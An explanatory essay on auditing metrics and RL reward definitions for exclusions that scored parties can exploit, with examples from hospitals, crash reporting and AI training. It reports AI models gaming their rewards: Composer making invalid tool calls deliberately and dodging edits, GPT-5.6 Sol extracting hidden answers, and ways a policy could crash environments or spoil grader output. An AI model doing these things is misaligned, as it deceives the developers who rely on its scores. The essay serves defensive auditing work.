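# Auditing metric and reward definitions for exploitable exclusions

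## What an exclusion is and how activity escapes through it

A metric is a rule that turns events into a number, and a reward is a metric that training pushes an AI system to increase. Hospitals, ambulance services and AI developers all use such numbers to guide their work, but none of the numbers counts everything. The people who write the rule leave some cases out on purpose, and a filter or an error handler removes others before anyone computes the score. Whoever is accountable for the number can then improve it by moving bad cases into the group that isn't counted. An audit for exploitable exclusions tries to find those gaps and to judge whether a repair has closed them.

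Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, ran into two such gaps while training its coding model, Composer, on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the training cycle, which takes about five hours. Cursor serves a version of the model to its users, collects billions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) from their sessions, turns the users' responses into reward signals and adjusts the model's weights. If the new version passes the company's tests, Cursor releases it to users.

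Composer calls tools, for instance to read a file or run a terminal command, and some of these calls are invalid. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, a natural way to handle broken data. Composer then learned to deliberately make invalid calls when it was likely to fail a task, because discarded examples never brought a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and counting them as negative examples.

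The other gap was that part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so Composer could not be penalized for code it didn't write. It began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. The reward never discouraged these questions, and the share of responses with an edit fell steeply. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function.

This is the company's own account, and we can't tell from it how common the broken calls became. Jackson and colleagues also argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users are less forgiving than a simulated benchmark. That protection works only if the user's displeasure affects the reward. It couldn't for the broken calls, because the filter discarded the whole example, including any reaction from the user.

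The *definition* of a metric is the full rule that turns raw events into a score, including filters and error handling. An *exclusion* is any case that the definition drops or scores as neutral, and an *escape* is an improvement in the score that comes from moving cases into an exclusion. A metric's *complement* is everything in the relevant population that it does not count. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that the economist Charles Goodhart described the wider problem in 1975, after central banks had made monetary measures into targets and the measures had broken down. It dates the popular wording, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, to Strathern in 1997.

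### The parts of a definition

A definition has six parts, and each can leave something out. The second example, alongside Composer, is the English four-hour target for emergency departments. Under this target, patients should spend no longer than four hours in the department, from arrival to discharge or transfer to a ward (Cooke, *Intelligent use of indicators and targets to improve emergency care*). The hospital entries below for dropped records and aggregation are illustrations.

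| Part | Question | Four-hour target | Composer's live reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Whose cases could count at all? | People who arrive at an emergency department | Sessions of Composer's users |
| Unit counted | What is one case? | One visit | One example taken from a session |
| Qualifying rule | What makes a case good or bad? | The patient leaves within four hours | The user's response, and the edits made |
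| Time window | When does the clock start and stop? | Arrival to discharge or transfer | Feedback, usually within an hour of an edit |
| Dropped records | What disappears before scoring? | Say, a visit with no departure time on file | Originally, invalid tool calls |
| Aggregation | How do cases become one number? | Say, the share of visits within the limit | Signals pooled over billions of tokens |

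The unit counted can cause harm even when no records are left out. *Notes on Targeting* (2023) observes that when the target is a number of operations, people tend to do many simple ones instead of a single long, complex one. A difficult patient takes longer to treat but counts the same as an easy one.

Dropping records can change a result by a large factor, even when it looks like routine cleanup. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs for it, that the model completes half the time. In some runs the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts cheating runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. From the same runs, counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, and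 discarding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval is so wide because discarding those runs left no data for several of the long tasks that provide most of the information. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

One of Composer's two gaps was in the reward rule, which had no penalty for unwritten code, and a careful reader of the rule could have found it. The other was in the data pipeline, which dropped broken calls and could have done so even if the reward rule were faultless. Jackson and colleagues warn that "each seam in the stack" gives the model something to exploit, from data collection to the conversion of data into signals to the reward logic. An auditor who reads only the published definition of a metric will therefore miss the exclusions that a parser, a timeout or a retry rule creates.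 Often these exclusions exist because an engineer had to do something with records that would not load, not because anyone chose them as policy.

### Three ways out

Relabelling a case can remove it from the count. UK ambulance services had a target that 75% of emergency calls classed as possibly immediately life-threatening should get a response within eight minutes. If a dispatcher records a borderline call as one step less urgent, the target no longer covers it, but the ambulance arrives no sooner. The less urgent class is a *neighbouring category*, an unmeasured category into which someone can easily move a measured case. Similarly, a returning patient does not count as a readmission if the hospital keeps them under observation without admitting them. A *residual category* is a catch-all label such as "other", "invalid" or "not attempted", and almost any case can end up there. Composer's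 clarifying questions are only partly an example of relabelling. A request that would have produced a bad edit became a conversation, but the model's behaviour changed as well as the label.

A case can also move in time or place. *Notes on Targeting* describes patients held in ambulances outside the point at which the target's clock starts. They wait just as long, but the wait is not recorded. Staff can also move a patient to an unsuitable bed shortly before the four hours run out. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe how a cleaning robot meant to minimise visible clutter could hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables.

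The remaining way is to make the case invalid, as Composer did with its broken calls. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, found a hole of this kind while designing their training setup, before any model could use it. They were training groups of language-model agents on software and other tasks, and considered running the agents' programs in a jail, a locked-down compartment, with grading set to raise an error whenever the jail failed. But an agent could disable the jail and so turn every grade into an error, which would abort the session without a grade. They rejected the design and now record a jail failure in the result's metadata. Auditors can also search for such holes with a *hack agent*, a model they instruct to score well without doing the task.

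Invalid cases are hard to audit because they look like equipment faults, and many of them are. A discarded training example may also leave no trace, whereas a relabelled ambulance call is still recorded in another column, where somebody can count it.

### Rewards, groups and advantages

We need some terms from reinforcement learning to explain why a model in training drifts towards an exclusion. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A language model trains in an *environment*, which is a family of tasks with tools and a grader. An *episode*, or rollout, is one attempt by the model at one task, from start to recorded ending. The *grader* is the program or model that judges the attempt, and the reward is the number it returns. In Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), an episode is a prompt followed by a series of actions, each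 with one or more tool calls, and the reward depends on the correctness, succinctness and style of the resulting code. The *policy* is the model seen as a rule for choosing its next action.

A raw reward does not tell the training algorithm whether an attempt was good for that particular task. A common method therefore lets the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with each other. *ClawGym II* (2026) gives the standard form, the group-relative advantage:

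advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

with a tiny constant added to the denominator so that it is never zero. The update makes the actions in an episode more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. At zero it leaves them alone. Some developers omit the division. Cursor does, because in a group where every attempt is equally correct, dividing by a very small deviation blows up trivial differences in behaviour. The sign is the same in both versions, and the sign is what matters for escapes.

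Take a group of eight attempts, with reward 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. For k passes among n attempts, *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) derives an advantage of √((n−k)/k) for each pass and −√(k/(n−k)) for each failure. With n = 8 this gives:

| Passes out of eight | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure | Without the division (pass, failure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875, −0.125 |
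| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75, −0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50, −0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125, −0.875 |

*Masking* an episode means leaving it out of the training update, so its effective advantage is zero. In the row with two passes, a failed attempt has an advantage of −0.58 and a masked one has 0, so an attempt that is going to fail gets a higher advantage if it becomes unscorable. The update lowers the probability of the actions that led to graded failures but does not directly change the probability of the broken call. Since the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, the broken call gains part of the probability that those actions lose.

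The numbers for the rest of the group barely change. If one of the six failures breaks off and the algorithm recomputes the group over the remaining seven attempts, a pass is worth +1.58 and a failure −0.63. If all six break off, only the two passes remain, so their rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The pass rate among graded attempts has then risen from 25% to 100% although the model has not solved any more tasks, and nothing in the update pushes the policy back.

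A policy gains by breaking its calls selectively, at the moment when an attempt has visibly gone worse than its siblings. The advantages of the graded attempts always add up to zero, so a policy that broke its calls at random would gain nothing on average. A *trivial policy*, one that does no real work, would also gain nothing by always emitting a broken call, because it would always receive zero. Jackson and colleagues do not say how Cursor computes advantages in live training, where users mostly make a request only once. If easy and hard requests share a baseline there, then hard tasks as a whole fall below it and become worth escaping from the first step, which would fit the behaviour they report.

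In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) report the clearest experiment on how dropping episodes affects a policy. They used PPO, which replaces the group mean with a critic, a second network that predicts the expected reward. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 200 programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer, and compared three ways of treating answers that hit the limit. When they dropped these answers from the training of both networks, the reward on finished answers rose, but the share of unfinished answers approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low. This happened because a critic trained only on finished answers learns E[R | s, C], the expected reward R for prompt s given completion C. If the critic is accurate, the policy update follows the gradient of that same quantity, which leaves out the probability that the model finishes. Keeping the unfinished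 answers in the critic's training reduced truncation and gave the highest overall reward of the three treatments, though truncation still spiked late in that run.

Results from other work on overlong answers are mixed. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that masking a larger share of them made a coding model's outputs grow faster and settle closer to the limit. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that answers were longer with masking when the limit was 20,000 tokens and shorter when it was 8,000. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), masking helped while limits were tight, because penalties on cut-off answers added noise, but at 32,000 tokens the run without masking performed better and produced more concise answers. Cursor saw no benefit at small scale and does not mask. So giving an outcome a neutral score does not always lead a policy to produce more of it. The effect probably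 depends on how easily a failing attempt can qualify for the exclusion, and deliberately breaking a tool call is very easy.

### When leaving the count is legitimate

Scoring every dropped case as a failure would close the exclusion, but it would also introduce false zeros. Zarov and colleagues point out that a training system can retry or drop a lost session, but it learns from a false zero as if it were a real outcome, and because such zeros correlate with behaviour, they bias the learning. The training runs in *Explore More, Drift Less* count an attempt as a failure if the agent's own infinite loop causes a timeout, but remove it from the group before scoring if the server crashes through its own fault. This attribution is a heuristic, and the paper acknowledges that if the policy caused a fault that the server reports as its own, the attempt would be removed and the results would look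 better than they were.

A rise in clarifying questions is also hard to interpret. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so the rise could be an improvement, an escape, or some of each. Results against the four-hour target are just as hard to interpret from outside. Cooke grants that focused targets can drive improvement, and some patients reach a ward in under four hours because the hospital got better at finding beds. But *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* argues that when reported performance meets a target, neither the government nor the public can tell whether all is well, whether unmeasured care has worsened as a result, whether the hospital has met the letter of the target but defeated its purpose, or whether it has concealed a miss.

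A *conservation check* tests whether measured and unmeasured cases still sum to a total that relabelling cannot change. The *offset ratio* divides the rise in neighbouring categories by the fall in the measured one. If bad edits fall by 100 and clarifying questions rise by 80, the ratio is 0.8. Counts like these suggest where the bad edits went, but they don't measure whether the 80 extra questions were good ones. To judge that, an auditor has to find out what happened to the moved cases, if possible with an *independent outcome*, a measure of the intended result that the metric under audit neither produces nor rewards. For Composer, the auditor would read the requests behind the questions to see whether those requests were ambiguous and whether the user ended up with working code. For the ambulances, the auditor would time the patient from the moment the vehicle reached the hospital.

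## Listing everything the definition leaves out

To list the exclusions, the auditor first diagrams the path a case takes from the raw event to the final number, including any averaging steps. The auditor then marks every *exit*, which is a point where the case could drop out or receive a neutral score. The diagram has to follow the code as well as the published definition. To test it, the auditor can pick fifty raw events at random and trace what happened to each. If an event can't be traced, the diagram is missing an exit.

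The auditor then gives each exit, or way a case can leave the count, a line with four entries: who decides that a case leaves; what the scored party must put in, risk or give up to move it out, such as effort, time, discovery or reward elsewhere; what the case scores inside the count and outside it; and whether a log records the departure. An exit is most worrying when the scored party's own action or estimate determines whether a case leaves.

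The score an excluded case receives is easy to get wrong, because it isn't always zero. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), a study of how coding agents manage their working memory, includes a metric for the share of literal facts that survive when software shortens an item in that memory. An item with no facts gets the full score of 1. For instructions, the mean is 0.862 with those items included and 0.311 without them. If both figures are simple averages, about 80% of the instructions had no facts to lose, and their default scores account for most of the 0.862 mean.

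### Exits in a training pipeline

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's technical report on two language models, describes a reinforcement-learning pipeline in enough detail to identify many of its exits. At each training step, the system attempts 1,568 tasks, most of them coding, 16 times each. For most of the coding tasks, the initial advantage is undivided, as at Cursor, so in a group with four passes, each pass has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The table uses such a group, but its rows for environment start and stop conditions describe what a pipeline of this kind could do, not what Xiaomi does.

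| Exit | Who decides | Cost of moving a case | Score inside, then outside | What the log should hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task filters | The developers, before training | The model can't move a case | No score outside | Rejected tasks, with reasons |
| Environment start | The infrastructure, or a command that crashes it | Low if an ordinary command is enough | −0.25, then 0 if the trainer drops the attempt | The fault and the last command before it |
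| Stop conditions | The trainer | The attempt has to run long | −0.25, then 0 if the trainer drops it | How every attempt ended |
| Grader errors | The grading model | Unknown | −0.19 for a confirmed hack, then +0.75 | The grader's raw output |
| Masks on malformed calls | A rule-based check | Almost nothing | −0.25, then a larger penalty | Flagged calls, in passes and in failures |
| Removal of all-pass and all-fail groups | The sampler | All 16 attempts must agree | 0, then 0 | Task and outcome of each removed group |

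Task filters run before the model's first attempt, so the model can't exploit them, but they limit which tasks any later result covers. Xiaomi's filters remove duplicate, malformed and non-reproducible tasks. If a task has a reference solution, its tests must also give the same results in eight reruns. This removes tests that often fail at random but misses many that fail only occasionally. A test that misfires one time in twenty has a 66% chance of getting through all eight reruns. The removed tasks are probably not a random sample. Software whose behaviour depends on timing is hard to test repeatably, so a model trained on the filtered tasks will get less training on that kind of software.

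Timing can exclude attempts without anyone choosing to exclude them. When Xiaomi's trainer has enough finished attempts to fill a batch, it interrupts the unfinished ones and resumes them in the next round, so slow attempts arrive late but aren't lost. Even so, short attempts finished first after each start-up, and the scheduler, which used them to estimate typical lengths, set its estimate too low and ran out of memory. A pipeline that discarded the unfinished attempts would bias its training data toward short ones in the same way. In other incidents, a cluster failure crashed the machines that ran cybersecurity tasks, and the grader became unreachable over the network. After any such interruption, the auditor should ask what happened to the attempts in progress and whether anything the model did could have caused the interruption.

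The grader exit has the largest gain per case. In most of the coding tasks, a grading model reads all the attempts in a group together, ranks the passing ones by quality and looks for reward hacking. If it confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked or external answer, the system resets that attempt's reward to zero and recomputes the group's advantages. If the grader's output is unusable, the system falls back to the original advantages, so a hack in that group keeps its pass. In a group of n attempts, this makes the hack's advantage 1 − 1/n higher than it would be after a reset, however many others pass. For a group of 16, the difference is 0.94. *MiMo-V2.6* reports no case of a model spoiling the grader's output on purpose. But the grader works in a shared workspace that contains the submitted patches, so an auditor should check whether anything in a patch can make the grader's output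 unusable.

A developer can mask malformed tool calls without giving the model a way to escape penalties. Cursor discarded the examples that contained malformed calls, so Composer benefited from making them. Xiaomi masks a malformed call only when the attempt has a positive advantage, because the call would otherwise share in the reward. When the advantage is negative, the system multiplies the penalty on the call by a factor greater than one, so a failing model can't improve its score by making a malformed call.

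The sampler removes a group when all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail. The update loses nothing, because every advantage in such a group is already zero, but removal changes any pass rate computed from the training batch. If the model solves a task one time in twenty and the attempts are independent, all 16 fail 44% of the time. In the groups that remain, the task's pass rate appears to be 9% instead of 5%. Removal can also hide hacks, because the grader examines only groups with mixed outcomes. If all 16 attempts exploit the same leak, a hack count taken from the grader will miss them. Xiaomi also audits attempts offline during training, which could find such a leak.

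### Deciding which exit to examine first

A long inventory needs an order, and a simple rule gives one:

priority = (score outside − score inside − cost) × share of cases that could move

The model's loss from triggering an exclusion has to be in the same units as the score. Suppose an ordinary command can crash the environment, the trainer then drops the attempt, and the model loses 0.05 by causing the crash. In the group with four passes, the gain on a failing attempt is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. Twelve of the 16 attempts fail, so the priority is 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15.

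The grader exit gains 0.89 per case. The share of attempts with confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout Xiaomi's training, so the exit's priority would be at most 0.018, assuming the same cost. The crash exit ranks first by a wide margin, although each case that uses it gains much less. Malformed calls have a negative priority, and removing uniform groups has none because no attempt gains from it.

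The share is the least reliable number in this calculation. It should cover every case that *could* move, but a log shows only those that have moved and been noticed. If 17% of attempts could pass by hacking and also spoil the grader's output, the grader exit would rank above the crash exit. An exit without a log should therefore get the largest share that the other evidence allows, which puts it near the top until someone adds the log. Exits can also become easier to use during training. A model can't be rewarded for using an exit it has never found, but once it has found one, each further use takes little effort. An auditor should therefore recompute the order during a long training run.

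The rule ranks exits by how strong an incentive the scored party has to use them. This ranking is a poor guide to how much an exit distorts the published result. For example, removing uniform groups has a priority of zero but can still raise a 5% pass rate to 9%.

### How far the excluded cases could move the result

For a success rate, the possible distortion has exact limits. Let r be the reported success rate and e the share of all cases that the definition excludes. If x is the unknown success rate among the excluded cases, then

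full rate = (1 − e)r + ex

If the reported success rate is r and the definition excludes a share e of cases, the full rate lies between (1 − e)r, if every excluded case failed, and (1 − e)r + e, if every one succeeded. The width of this range always equals the excluded share, but the reported rate is usually not at the midpoint. With 80% reported and 10% excluded, the lower limit is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% and the upper limit is 72% + 10% = 82%, so the full rate could be up to eight points below the reported rate or up to two points above it.

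The lower limit is also the result of a pure escape. If 100 cases include 72 successes and 28 failures, moving ten of the failures into an exclusion raises the reported rate to 72 out of 90, or 80%. A rise from 72% to 80% with 10% of cases newly excluded can therefore occur without any improvement. Small exits also add up. Three in a row that each drop 5% of the cases reaching them remove 14% of the original cases.

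These limits hold whatever the outcomes of the excluded cases, and an auditor can narrow them considerably by checking a sample of those cases. If 10 of 50 randomly chosen excluded cases are successes, the success rate among all excluded cases is probably between 11% and 33%, which puts the full rate between about 73% and 75%. The auditor can only do this if the raw records still exist, which is another reason to log every exit.

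Evaluations of AI agents can exclude far more than 10%. *Measure Before You Manage* compared six ways of handling an agent's memory on 24 tasks, or 144 possible runs. The researchers started 77 of them. Sixteen broke off, mostly because they could not meet a memory limit, and the remaining runs on those tasks never started. Of the 61 that finished, the comparison uses only the 48 from the eight tasks that all six methods finished. A method that discards the oldest items first used all its allowed steps on seven of those eight tasks, and one that discards the least recently requested items did so on four. Depending on the results for the other 16 tasks, the rate over all 24 could be anywhere from 29% to 96% for the first method and from 17% to 83% for the second, so the eight tasks can't establish which method runs out of steps more often. The paper limits its conclusions to the completed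 tasks and doesn't score the missing runs as zero. The 13 finished runs left out of the comparison could narrow these ranges a little.

A time horizon isn't a share, so the formula doesn't fit it, but the auditor can still score the disputed cases both ways and recompute. The three estimates that METR published for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 came from doing just that:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
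|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

All three figures depend on METR detecting cheating, and METR considers none of them robust. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, to score better without solving the task as intended. It detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Any cheating run it missed counts as a success in all three rows, so even 11.3 hours isn't a strict lower limit. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, which led it to believe that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

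### Which crashes count

Official statistics also exclude some cases, and a regulation often states the exclusions more exactly than a company's code does. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes that involve driving automation. The rules differ between automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task in at least some conditions, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed but have a human driver who must stay fully engaged.

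Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, a crash on a public road can count if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. For both kinds of system, the company must report the crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, if an air bag deploys, or if a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. A tow-away by itself requires a report only for an automated driving system.

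Companies include less severe crashes of automated driving systems in a monthly report if they expect the property damage to exceed $1,000. At or below that amount, they include a crash only if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. The count therefore excludes a crash in which another driver hits the automated vehicle if the company itself estimates the damage at $1,000 or less.

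The damage threshold was new in 2025. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's public guide, lists further changes. Only one company now reports a crash unless another has different information, and companies no longer file a monthly report when they have nothing to report. NHTSA wanted to reduce unnecessary burdens, and fewer duplicates make the data cleaner. But a fall in reports after June 2025 may come from the new rules rather than safer vehicles. Without the monthly report, it is also harder to distinguish a company that had no crashes from one that failed to report them.

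A company must report only crashes it has notice of, whether from the vehicle, a customer, the press or a lawsuit. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and many send little data to the manufacturer, which may never hear of a crash. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with advanced telemetry may report more crashes because it learns of more. A manufacturer can even save money by missing crashes, since weaker telemetry is cheaper to build. NHTSA's own charts then omit reports that list the type of system engaged as unknown. Those crashes stay in a separate public file, where an auditor can count them.

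Tesla also publishes its own crash figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives the company's count as 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion miles in the US and Canada. For the most part a major collision enters this count when an air bag or another single-use safety device fires. It counts against the system if the system was active within five seconds of the crash, as the safety researcher Koopman (2025) notes in *New Tesla FSD safety data*. The same crash can therefore fall inside one count and outside another:

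| Crash | Order, automated driving system | Order, Level 2 | Tesla's major collisions with the system active |
|---|---|---|---|
| System switched off ten seconds before impact, air bag fires | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Vehicle towed, no injury, no device fires | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Cyclist struck, no device fires | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |
| $3,000 of damage and nothing else | Counts, monthly | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
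| Another car hits the vehicle, $600 of damage | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

The air-bag condition excludes most crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which closed an investigation of Tesla's older Autopilot system, found that air bags deployed in only 18% of police-reported crashes in the US. Tesla's separate count of minor collisions may include some of the rest, since Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, describes low-severity collisions as events in which the restraint system nearly fired. Severe crashes can also be missed, because the car needs a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna to send its data. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data.

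These exclusions matter most when the comparison group has different exclusions. For its US average, Tesla uses a federal sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. That sample includes tow-aways without an air-bag deployment, which Tesla's own count leaves out, so the difference makes Tesla look safer. Tesla replies that unavoidable differences in reporting could skew the average either way, and that many crashes never reach the police. Tesla gives more weight to comparing its own cars with the system on and off, because the same telemetry records both.

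That comparison accounts for the air-bag condition but not the five-second window. A crash eight seconds after the driver takes over presumably counts as manual driving, so it moves from one side of the comparison to the other. Tesla says it uses the window because drivers need time to recognise a hazard and take control, but Koopman argues that this can take much longer than five seconds. In 55 crashes from the Autopilot investigation, the driver seemed to have switched off the automatic steering unintentionally, and 43 of these crashes happened less than five seconds after the override. A five-second window would therefore catch most crashes of this kind but could miss up to 12 of the 55.

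NHTSA's investigators reviewed 956 crashes and made their own exclusions, setting aside 131 as indeterminate, 165 because another vehicle was at fault, and 81 because Autopilot was unrelated or not fully engaged. These groups included 15 of the 29 fatal crashes. The agency published each group as a separate row with its number of fatal crashes, so a reader who disagrees with an exclusion can add those cases back and recompute the totals.

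## Attacking the definition before it is used

The priorities in an inventory are estimates. Before anyone relies on the metric, an auditor can test them by trying to score well without doing the work. It makes sense to start with the easiest attack. A program that gives the same answer to everything takes minutes to write. A search for loopholes in the written rule can take days, mostly because an expert has to check the results. A hack agent needs a working environment, many attempts and a reliable way to tell whether its successes are real, so there is little point in building one while a program that only prints "error" still earns most of the marks.

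### Policies that do no work

For every exit in the inventory, the auditor writes a trivial policy that always takes it. These policies might do nothing, quit after the first step, return an error, or give the same answer to every question. Doing nothing is worth trying even on database-editing tasks, because sometimes the correct final state is the original one. Each policy should score about zero. If one scores well above zero, the environment has a *constant-answer floor*, and a model can get those points without learning the task.

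Zarov and colleagues fixed such floors in 16 of their training environments. In one, agents had to write a graphics driver, which compiles shaders, the small programs that compute what appears on a screen. In 93% of the visible compilation tests, the expected result was a failure, so a driver that always reported failure passed nearly all of them. The three best sessions scored between 0.71 and 0.76. About 80% of each score, or roughly 0.6, came from always reporting failure, whereas the best honest driver scored 0.37 in total.

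Another environment asked for an interpreter for WebAssembly, a compact program format that web browsers can run. Printing "error" for every program earned 28.74 points, 75% of the best honest result, and 53 of 225 sessions ended on exactly that score. Zarov and colleagues look for such clusters because many sessions with exactly the same score usually mean a floor. The graphics drivers would be harder to spot this way, since the best three earned other points on top of those from constant failure. For such cases, the team also rebuilt the three best submissions in each environment and checked what they did.

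Both of these checks need training sessions, and the team made many of its discoveries from sessions rather than from reading code. But anyone could have run an always-failing driver before training began. The team has since added automatic tests that confirm that always passing, always failing, returning nothing and giving a constant answer all score about zero.

A trivial policy's output can depend on its input. In a chemistry environment, agents had to name the ingredients for making a given molecule, and the grader measured how closely their answers resembled the true ingredients. A molecule resembles its own ingredients, so returning the target molecule scored 0.67, while honest wrong answers averaged between 0.37 and 0.59. In some prediction tasks, the developers had set the scale's zero point low enough that always predicting the mean earned a positive score. An auditor's set of trivial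 policies should therefore include one that copies its input and one that predicts the mean.

Taking an exit selectively can raise the score even when always taking it looks harmless, as happened with Composer's broken calls. So the auditor should also score a policy that works honestly and leaves only when it is failing. The auditor can do this without new runs by taking recorded attempts, marking some of the failures as if they had gone through the exit, and recomputing the score. If the score rises, the exit rewards selective use.

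### Credit that guessing can't earn

Most constant-answer floors exist because one answer is correct far more often than the others. Chance-corrected credit removes the floor by subtracting what a guesser would earn. For tasks with two classes, such as accepting valid inputs and rejecting invalid ones, Zarov and colleagues use a statistic called Youden's J:

J = share of valid cases accepted + share of invalid cases rejected − 1

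A policy that rejects everything gets 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. A policy that accepts cases at random with probability p accepts, on average, a share p of the valid cases and rejects a share 1 − p of the invalid ones, so its average J is also zero for any p. A policy can get reliably above zero only if its answers depend on whether the case is valid. The table shows this calculation for 100 cases, 7 valid and 93 invalid.

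| Policy | Valid accepted | Invalid rejected | Plain accuracy | Product of the two shares | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 0 of 7 | 93 of 93 | 93% | 0 | 0 |
| Flip a coin (average) | Half | Half | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Partly working program | 5 of 7 | 70 of 93 | 75% | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Perfect program | 7 of 7 | 93 of 93 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Plain accuracy ranks the policy that rejects everything well above the partly working program. Multiplying the two shares fixes that ranking but still rewards guessing. A cryptography environment used this product within each group of test cases. Giving every case the same verdict earned nothing, but flipping a coin earned a quarter of the available points. In a simulation, a coin-flipping guesser scored about 12,200, while a partial reference implementation scored 1,500.

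Youden's J can bring back the same floor if the grader computes it over small groups and raises negative values to zero, because unlucky guesses then no longer offset lucky ones. With one valid and one invalid case per group, a coin flip gets both right a quarter of the time and averages 0.25, the same as its score under the product. With ten of each, it still averages about 0.09. The grader should either compute J over the whole test set or keep the negative values.

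The formula also depends on every case getting a verdict. If the grader leaves crashed cases out of both shares, a program can raise its score by crashing on cases it would otherwise get wrong. The partly working program in the table would reach a perfect J of 1 if it crashed on exactly the 25 cases it now gets wrong. Both denominators therefore have to stay fixed at 7 and 93, so that a crash counts as a wrong answer.

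### Loopholes in the written rule

In the next attack, a person or a model sees only the written definition and tries to hit the target without doing the work. An outsider helps because a metric's designers know what they meant and may not notice that the text permits something else.

Some of these attacks need only arithmetic. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to published research on self-driving cars. In one check, the auditor picks two outcomes that people would rank without hesitation and computes the total reward for each. The researchers compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could estimate both totals for nine reward functions, and seven of them gave the crash the higher total.

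A stricter check finds the risk of a crash at which driving and staying parked are worth the same. If p is the probability that a trip succeeds at that point, then

reward(parked) = p × reward(success) + (1 − p) × reward(crash)

Suppose parking earns 0, a successful 10 km trip earns 1, and a crash earns −10. Driving then scores better than parking on average if the car completes more than ten trips per crash, or one crash every 105 km if crashes happen halfway through a trip. To require a million kilometres per crash, the crash penalty would have to be about 100,000. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, though one of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

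An auditor can make the same comparison for every exit by pairing an honest failure with an identical attempt that takes the exit just before the end. Composer's original reward would have failed this check, because a broken call scored better than an honest failure. Knox and colleagues also recommend looking for outcomes that the reward omits. If the reward omits passenger comfort, a car can brake hard without penalty.

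Tax law offers a harder test of whether a model can find loopholes in a text. Blair-Stanek, a tax lawyer, and the computer scientists Holzenberger and Van Durme want lawmakers to be able to scan bills for loopholes before adopting them. In a Johns Hopkins article quoted by AIwire (2023), Van Durme described the proposed tool as "like a spell checker, but for tax shelters". In their original article, *Shelter Check*, the three warned that if large accounting or law firms build such a tool first, the treasury could lose a great deal of money without noticing.

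*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on 36 known American tax strategies. For each one, the model received the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and had to propose a strategy. A tax expert then judged whether the proposal would work under those texts. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a working strategy in 11 of the 36 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7. Both models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better.

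One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. It exploited a gap in the time window of a rule against abusing paired investments, by closing both halves of the pair within a single tax year. In an article excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026), the researchers call the strategy "probably a loser in court". A court can look past a statute's wording to its purpose. A loophole that would fail there may still work against a metric, because a grader that runs a fixed program only applies the definition as written.

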